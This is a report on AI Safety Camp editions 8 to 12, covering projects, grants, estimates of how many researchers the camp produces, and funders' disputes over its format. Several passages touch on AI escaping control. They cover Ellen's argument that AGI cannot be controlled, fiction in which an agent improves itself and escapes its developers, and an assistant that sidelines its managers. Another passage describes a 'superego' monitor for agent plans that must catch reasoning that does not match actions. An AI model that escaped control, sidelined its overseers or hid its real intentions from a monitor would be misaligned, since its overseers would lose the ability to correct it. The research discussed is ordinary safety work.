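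Robert Kralisch's team compared two broad approaches to alignment research. It favoured designing AI systems that people can interpret from the start, but found that doing this carefully takes a lot of time. It was more wary of "positive attractors", an approach it thought might lead to real solutions but could also encourage less careful research. The team reached these judgments through discussion, and other researchers could reasonably disagree.

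### The argument that nobody can control AGI

Remmelt Ellen's projects in editions 8 and 10 both concerned the claim that nobody can control artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ellen defines as "self-sufficient learning machinery". The argument has roughly these steps:

1. AGI consists of many physical and software components, which affect their surroundings in countless ways.
2. Some of these effects help the components last longer or spread. Such components become more common over time, as in biological evolution, even if nobody intended it.
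3. To stop this, a control system would have to detect, model and correct the harmful effects.
4. A more intelligent system needs more components, and the number of ways they can interact grows faster than any control system's ability to keep track.
5. Some effects therefore escape correction. Selection favours the ones that sustain the machinery, and in the long run these destabilise societies and ecosystems and lead to mass extinction.

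The fourth step has some appeal because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten switches have 1,024 combinations and 20 have over a million, so a controller that must examine each combination soon falls behind.

But controllers rarely have to do that. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking the air molecules, because it only needs to correct the temperature. Similarly, an AI's control system might limit how components copy themselves or change, without predicting everything they could do. Ellen's conclusion needs the further premise that some uncorrected effects will always build up into a catastrophe before anyone can stop them. That premise is the weakest part of the argument, because having too many effects to track doesn't make the untracked ones dangerous.

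A participant from edition 6 who debated Ellen at length similarly held that a superintelligent AI could control any effects that evolution might select for. Ellen considered this unsound because the AI would itself have too many components to monitor. Ellen thought the objections of another critic, Quintin Pope, treated AGI too much like a set of internal agents that one can track.

Other critics said they couldn't follow the argument, or that it made no sense. Ellen replied that finding an argument unconvincing is not a counterargument, and asked them to point out the flaw. That is a fair request, but Ellen is claiming that something is impossible, which takes much more proof than claiming it is hard. A reader who can't reconstruct the proof has good reason not to accept it.

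Ellen responded by putting a core part of the argument into mathematics. In edition 10, Ellen managed a project on the "hashiness" model, with Anders Sandberg as research lead. Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu worked on it, and Forrest Landry, whose arguments Ellen had been defending, supervised. The model compares the range of effects that evolution can act on with the range that a control system can handle. Ellen described it as a toy model to show that the first range is always larger and that the gap widens.

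The team was more cautious in its own summary, calling the project a first, exploratory step. It asked whether the resources needed for control grow in proportion as an agent changes, grow exponentially or jump suddenly at some point. If they grow in proportion, a larger control system could keep up, and the argument fails within its own model. Exponential growth would support Ellen, though someone would still have to show that real AI systems behave like the model. The team did not report an answer, so the critics' main objections still stand.

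### Stories, campaigns and tools

Outreach projects aim to change what people believe or do, so counting readers or conversations measures only the first step. Karl von Wendt's edition 8 team mapped ways AI could become uncontrollable, then wrote two of them up as stories. In "Agentic Mess", open-source developers connect existing language models into an agent that improves itself and escapes their control. In "A Friendly Face", a leading company under competitive pressure releases a helpful assistant against its safety team's advice. The assistant makes better decisions than the managers, who become figureheads. The team's main point was that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent to get out of control.

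"A Friendly Face" received 65 points and 21 comments on LessWrong, and "Agentic Mess" received 46 points and five comments. That is a decent reception for fiction by volunteers, but most of those readers already knew about these dangers. The team also made a video of "Agentic Mess", which had a better chance of reaching other people.

In edition 10, the two-person Stop AI team campaigned directly to the public. Finn van der Velde and Sam Kirchner made short videos and posts accusing AI companies of recklessness, gave presentations, and handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months. They wrote that they had talked to thousands of people, but they didn't report how many changed their minds, joined or contacted a politician. Chris Gerrby's team, which explored ways to expand PauseAI, gave no membership figures in its summary either.

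Nell Watson's two projects developed a tool across two editions. The edition 8 team designed a system for ordinary users to teach an AI their values. Users would label examples and react to generated scenarios instead of preparing training data themselves. The team ran a pilot study to demonstrate the design and, in its words, "begin to validate" that this made the task easier.

In edition 10, Watson applied the same interest in personal values to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Watson's new team built a "superego", a separate program that checks an agent's plans before the agent acts. It combines safety rules that apply to everyone with a user's own list, such as allergies, religious prohibitions or company policies. The user sets, on a scale of 1 to 5, how strictly the agent must follow each of these. The superego can block a step, ask for clarification or suggest a safer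 alternative. The team also wanted a marketplace where people could share their rules.

A useful superego would prevent harmful actions without blocking too many harmless ones. The team had a working prototype and reported that it needed only modest extra computing power. It planned to use AgentHarm, an existing benchmark for harmful behaviour by agents, and to survey users about trust, but its summary gives no results from either. The design relies partly on reading the agent's written reasoning. If that reasoning doesn't match what the agent is about to do, the superego has to detect the problem from the action alone.

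Other tools were for researchers. The 16 people in edition 10's Autostructures project used AI to turn informal ideas into diagrams and models, combine models from different fields, and adapt explanations to each reader. They shared presentations of their interfaces. Users would have to judge whether such tools help, and the team named no users outside the project in its summary.

### Tracing edition 9

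Edition 9's results are harder to follow because Linsefors's closing notice had no summaries. The easiest project to trace is SatisfIA, which Jobst Heitzig announced as a camp project in November 2023 under the title "AI that satisfies without overdoing it". The first in a series of posts on its "aspiration-based designs" came out on 28 April 2024, the edition's last day. These designs give an agent a target to meet instead of a score to maximise, which addresses the same danger as soft optimisation. The posts give other researchers something definite to criticise, which is the first condition for useful theory.

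Also in November 2023, Bogdan-Ionut Cirstea proposed a literature review on whether AI could automate alignment research. Two posts closely match the project. One, which has the camp's name in its title, reviews work on whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The other surveys studies of models' step-by-step reasoning. It appeared in July 2024, over two months after the camp ended, so at least some of the work continued.

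"Talking to Congress" very probably belongs to edition 9 too, since it has the camp's tag and came out in March 2024. It examines whether voters can influence policy by contacting their legislators, which campaigns should know before asking supporters to do so. It got 14 points and no comments on LessWrong, so there is little sign that campaigners noticed it.

Data Disclosure was a project in edition 9. The camp's organisers list a small grant that followed it, which shows that a funder saw promise in the project, but they don't describe any result.

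The link is weaker for Jacob Haimes's podcast interviews with Peter Park of StakeOut.AI. They appeared in March 2024 with the camp's tag, but Haimes had used the same tag in December, before the teams started, for an interview about applications. The Park interviews may have come from a project, or Haimes may have tagged them because he thought people at the camp would want to hear them.

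## What followed the projects, and the dispute over the format

### Grants, jobs and organisations

The team that became the AI Standards Lab also attracted more money than any other. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024), in *Funding Case*, listed the grants that projects from all editions had received after the camp. They put the total at $1.4 million, and the entries add up to $1,378,000:

| Edition | Projects with listed grants | Amount |
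|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bounded Rationality | $30,000 |
| 3 | Modelling Cooperation | $240,000 |
| 4 | Survey | $5,000 |
| 5 | Pessimistic Agents; Multi-Objective Alignment | $49,000 |
| 6 | LMs as Tools for Alignment; Modularity | $135,000 |
| 7 | AGI Inherent Non-Safety | $305,000 |
| 8 | Policy Proposals for High-Risk AI (now the AI Standards Lab) | $594,000 |
| 9 | Data Disclosure; VAISU | $20,000 |

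Four funders gave 43% of all the money to the edition 8 project, the only one from that edition with a grant on the list. The top three projects received 83%. The first nine editions had about 100 teams and the list names only 11, so the typical team received nothing. The grants fit what Ariel Gil, defending the camp during its fundraiser, called a "hits based" approach, in which a few successes have to make up for many failures.

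They can't show that edition 8 was better than edition 9, because edition 9's teams had finished only eight months before the organisers published the list. They are also a poor measure of research quality, because good work doesn't always need a grant and funders disagree about what is good. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports AI safety work, gave the $305,000 in the table to Ellen's own work on whether anyone can control AGI, but many others in the field find Ellen's argument unconvincing.

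The organisers also counted 43 jobs that former participants had taken and ten organisations they had founded. Their breakdown labels only 29 positions as jobs, so the 43 must include some internships or other roles. They said three of the organisations, the AI Standards Lab, AI Safety Support and Arb Research, grew out of conversations at the camp. The camp may have contributed less to the rest, such as the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The organisers don't see every job as a success, since they consider positions at OpenAI harmful on balance.

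Few of these totals can be traced to editions 8 to 10, but some participants described their own experiences on the fundraising page. In edition 9, Marcel Mir worked on a way for AI developers to disclose their training data for copyright purposes, very probably in the Data Disclosure project. The team submitted its work to a consultation by the EU's AI Office, and Mir was about to start a job at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels. Tristan Williams, who led a team in the same edition, wrote that two members had since turned to AI safety, and that at least one of them cited the project as a significant reason. These cases show that the camp can change careers, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people who comment on a fundraiser are likely to be the satisfied ones.

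### Estimating how many researchers the camp creates

The organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which published it in January 2024. Arb wanted to count counterfactual researchers, meaning people who would not have become AI safety researchers without the camp. It treated a field's productivity as the number of researchers multiplied by their effort, their individual productivity and how well the field matches them to projects. Arb reasoned that a short camp probably can't change the last three for long, and that only the number of researchers can keep growing without limit.

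Arb surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, about a tenth of the total. It also looked up the careers of 101 people from editions 4 to 6. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before, not counting their camp project or anything that followed from it. Arb then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed career towards AI safety.

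In the survey, four of the 24 said the camp had been pivotal in starting them on alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. If the camp made no difference to anyone who didn't reply, it was pivotal for 4 out of 249 people, or 1.6%. Arb thought the survey too prone to extreme opinions and settled on an estimate of 5 to 10%, with 70% confidence.

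To get the cost of one new researcher, Arb divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of people it converts. It assumed 100 participants and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000. The last row repeats the calculation with the survey's minimum:

| Share converted | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,500 | $187,500 |

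Arb's summary gives the middle of its range, $12,000 to $30,000. Arb compared this with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), another funder of AI safety work, which paid about $53,000 for a year of training and $80,000 for a year of research. At 1.6%, a cheap camp would still cost less than either grant, but an expensive one would cost more than twice as much as the year of research.

The 1.6% is probably too low. If the eight career changes are real, they alone make up 3.2% of the 249. But 5 to 10% may be too high, because people who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety and, as Arb acknowledged, some would have entered the field without it. Tracking similar people who didn't attend, such as rejected applicants, would have given a better estimate of how many.

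Ellen has publicly reported edition 10's actual spending as $189,000, including $110,000 on salaries for three organisers and $76,000 on stipends. The total works out to about $1,100 for each of the roughly 170 participants. If 5 to 10% of them became researchers because of the camp, each new researcher cost between $11,000 and $22,000. If only 1.6% did, each cost about $70,000. These figures exclude the value of the participants' own time.

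These figures use a conversion rate from older editions, though, and Arb tracked nobody from editions 8 to 10. Its sample wasn't especially flattering, since Ellen considers edition 4 one of the two worst. But the camp has changed its format since then, and the rate may have changed too. Arb also didn't judge the quality of the research, at the camp or afterwards, so a participant who published one weak paper could count as much as one who led an important research programme.

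Even an accurate rate wouldn't settle whether the camp is worth funding. Arb guessed that creating researchers helps the field slightly more than funding established ones, but noted that this would be wrong if money was the main shortage. In their appeal for edition 11, the organisers wrote that the field's bottlenecks had shifted to funding for salaries and to managing organisations. They still argued for keeping the camp running, because restarting it later would cost more and funding might recover. That is a reasonable argument for a small budget but a weaker one for expansion.

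### Papers and the comparison with MATS

The same month, the organisers announced that they had no money left to run another edition. Commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024), Thomas Kwa estimated a more than 30% chance that funders had turned the camp down for a good reason, and asked whether anyone had written the case against the camp.

Kwa began that case with the papers the organisers had listed in their appeal. Only two were from after 2021, one in what Kwa called a second-tier journal and the other at a conference workshop. That seemed to Kwa a poor rate for a camp with 52 participants in its latest edition. Linsefors replied that the list covered only direct results of projects, while most of the camp's value came from what people learned and did later. Ellen added that the organisers had never aimed for prestigious publications, and pointed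 to about 50 outputs, including forum posts.

Lucius Bushnaq, an edition 6 participant who later worked at Apollo Research, made the better objection that the list had only eight papers, going back to 2018, so the rate had hardly fallen. If the camp used to be good, as Kwa's colleagues said, the number of papers was little evidence that it had become worse. The organisers' list was also a poor basis for counting, since their later appeal for edition 11 still leaves out edition 8's 2023 paper on whether language models' answers match their explanations.

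Kwa suggested that a better measure would be the total value of the research that recent participants go on to produce, since a few people usually account for most of it. Linsefors agreed that this was worth considering but thought measuring it would take much more work. She was confident that the camp had some very successful alumni but less sure how many would have succeeded without it.

Kwa also doubted that the camp made good use of mentors' time, or that it could attract the best people now that MATS was more prestigious. Linsefors answered that the camp is for people MATS doesn't reach, and that MATS would make it unnecessary only if the most talented people were the only ones who mattered and MATS never rejected any of them. Some participants have gone on to MATS after the camp, and others can't leave a job or degree for a full-time programme. The camp also doesn't compete for well-known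 mentors, because it finds research leads through open applications.

Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research and had attended both the camp and MATS, thought MATS had more impact and higher-quality projects, but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Linsefors took this to mean the cost per participant, and estimated it at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and perhaps $50,000 for MATS. If Linsefors was right about MATS, edition 10's spending is consistent with Hobbhahn's guess.

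Hobbhahn and Bushnaq knew what the camp had done for them, but both had taken part in 2022, in an edition that Bushnaq remembered as having many established mentors. Bushnaq might never have entered the field without the camp and gave €5,000 to keep it going. Hobbhahn acknowledged that things might have changed since 2022. Bushnaq knew several people in edition 9 and, after a quick look, thought its projects were no worse on average than those of edition 6.

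Kwa's remaining doubt about the evidence was that the organisers had paid for the Arb assessment. Ellen called this a valid concern and advised readers to treat the assessment with some scepticism. Arb's co-founder Gavin Leech had stepped back and handed the work to Sam Holton, who had no links to the camp. But the second author, Misha Yagudin, had attended early editions, and the assessment names Leech as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Arb was therefore less independent than an evaluator should be, although it published its assumptions and the counts behind its estimates.

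### What funders thought of the leads and of Ellen

At least one funder had a reason of the kind Kwa suspected. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had assessed edition 8 for the LTFF. In a comment reposted under Remmelt and Linsefors's post, Habryka wrote that the research leads seemed markedly weaker than in earlier years and that almost none of their research directions looked exciting. Habryka considered funding only the promising teams, but found too few of them and recommended giving nothing. Habryka still approved of the LTFF's earlier grants to the camp, but thought the camp's past record was no longer a good guide because the new format depended so much on the leads.

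Unlike Arb's figures, this objection directly concerns editions 8 to 10. But it is limited because Habryka judged plans and people before the teams had done any work. The edition later produced the AI Standards Lab, which several funders went on to support. Habryka didn't name the teams worth funding in the comment, so the Lab's team may have been among them.

Linsefors responded that this was one person's opinion, and that people in AI safety often find most of the field's work unexciting. A camp open to many approaches will include projects that any given funder dislikes. She also pointed out that Habryka's change of mind coincided with a sharp fall in AI safety funding after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors. A refusal didn't always mean that a funder thought the camp was bad. SFF gave the camp $30,000 through its smaller grants but no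 main grant for the following edition, and its feedback included strong praise from one person and an explanation that about 100 projects were competing for less money.

Kwa also worried that Ellen kept sharing writing by Forrest Landry on why AGI can't be safe, which Kwa thought was almost certainly crankery. Kwa wondered whether Ellen could tell good research from bad. Linsefors replied that she and Ellen selected projects separately and that most were in her stream. Ellen admitted sharing some posts before they were clear enough.

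During the fundraising for edition 11, Habryka went further and said Ellen's role was the main reason for not supporting the camp. Habryka found Ellen's arguments incomprehensible and overconfident, and had heard several people hesitate to join the camp because of Ellen. Linsefors said Ellen had never accepted a project she would have rejected. Bushnaq agreed that Ellen was wrong about AGI, but had thought the same during edition 6 and still considered that edition excellent.

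Outsiders can't check the conversations Habryka described. The organisers reported a 65% rise in applications for edition 10, so Ellen's views don't seem to have put off applicants in general, though they could have kept away experienced researchers. Replacing Ellen would also be risky. Linsefors regarded Ellen as the only organiser with a long-term commitment, and estimated that without such a person the camp would have about an even chance of closing each year.

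Some people objected to the Stop/Pause projects themselves. Peter Barnett, a 2021 participant, feared that careless campaigning could make people in AI safety look uninformed, but still thought the camp was probably good overall. Ellen replied that the projects had narrow aims, such as assessing, but not running, a possible campaign directed at the US Congress. Austin Chen gave $1,000 to edition 11 but hesitated to give more, partly because of these projects.

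A commenter on Remmelt and colleagues' appeal suggested letting funders support only certain types of project. Ellen thought this would be hard to administer and could cause conflict within the camp. More than half of the organisers' time goes on communication and logistics shared by all teams. This shared work keeps the camp united, but a donor who likes the technical projects also has to help pay for the campaigns.

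### How strictly to choose projects

Linsefors defends light filtering partly because she has changed her mind about AI safety many times and thinks the solution may well be something nobody has thought of yet. If so, organisers who accept only projects they believe in could exclude the most valuable one. The camp therefore sets a minimum standard, and projects that meet it don't compete with one another. In her view, participants are adults who can read the project plan and decide whether it is worth their time.

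That makes the plans and the leads very important. Linsefors argued that a research lead doesn't have to be a good general mentor, because planning and running one project is easier than guiding someone's whole development. The organisers help improve the plan, and the lead has to do part of the work, which makes up for some of the lead's inexperience. Linsefors knew of one participant in edition 8 who regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere. She took this seriously but had met many others who found the camp useful.

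Chris Leong, who took part in 2020 and led a team in edition 10, was grateful to the camp but wanted it to filter projects more strictly. He argued that newcomers are still learning to judge whether a project could make a difference, so they shouldn't be expected to spot the weak ones. Requiring a more convincing theory of change would also help teach them to judge this. Linsefors replied that every project already needs a theory of change that makes sense. This only partly answers Leong, because a plan can make sense on its own assumptions even if those assumptions are unlikely to be true.

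I find Leong's argument more persuasive for a camp that mainly provides training. The edition 8 team working on debate between language models learned something useful by finding fundamental problems in its own project, but a team that never examines its assumptions may learn the wrong lesson.

### What the organisers concluded

Leads still choose their own teams, and the organisers' feedback on proposals remains the bottleneck. In *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, Linsefors asked for volunteers to help with this feedback in particular research areas. The organisers claim that the format is highly scalable, and more leads do bring more mentoring capacity, but each proposal still needs careful attention from someone who understands the subject.

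Edition 9 convinced Linsefors that two people could run the camp if necessary, but she later described running it at its current size as a job for three. In the budget for edition 11, $40,000 would pay two organisers to host 25 projects and $70,000 would pay three to host 35, a difference of $3,000 per extra project.

Edition 9 also looked cheaper than it was, because the organisers ran it unpaid and Ellen only later found money for back pay. Ellen has argued that steady funding would improve the camp by letting organisers plan ahead and work on it full time.

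The edition 11 budget ranked stipends after salaries. Research leads would each receive $1,500 and team members $1,000, if they said the money would help their work. Leads had priority, then members from low-income countries, then everyone else. Paying all of them would have taken $230,000 of the $300,000 goal. The organisers hoped stipends would keep people committed and spare them from taking other work. Leong said a stipend had reduced money worries and left more time for the project, while Williams thought there was reasonable doubt about whether stipends were worth the cost. The camp hasn't published a comparison of dropout rates with and without stipends.

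### Editions 11 and 12

The edition 11 appeal raised $45,115, just over the amount needed for two organisers. Linsefors became an adviser because she was tired of organising, leaving Ellen and Kralisch in charge. They advertised at least 27 projects, slightly more than they had promised for that sum, and the edition went ahead in early 2026.

The call for proposals, *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp*, required leads of Stop/Pause projects to have overseen similar work or to have a solid plan to recruit teammates who had. This partly addresses Barnett's fear of careless campaigning. At least two edition 11 leads had worked on edition 10 projects. Manuela García Toro was on the team that tried to expand PauseAI, and Ihor Kendiukhov co-wrote the paper on how models update their beliefs.

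In January 2026, Ellen announced in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* that the organisers would examine the assumptions behind research proposals more rigorously during applications. They wanted to help participants develop better research judgment, which is close to what Leong had asked for. The announcement doesn't explain how the checks would work or whether they would lead to more rejections. The checks would also add to the feedback that already limits the camp's size.

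Ellen estimated that edition 12's basic costs could reach $126,000 and asked for $90,000 in donations, which SFF offered to match. By late 2026 the appeal had raised about $40,300, nearly all from one donation, according to Ellen's profile on the crowdfunding site Manifund. Even if SFF matched every dollar, the edition would be about $45,000 short of the estimate without other funding. The LTFF, which gave the camp $85,000 in 2021, is unlikely to provide it. The fund's managers have decided to step down and close it, according to a notice displayed with *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*.
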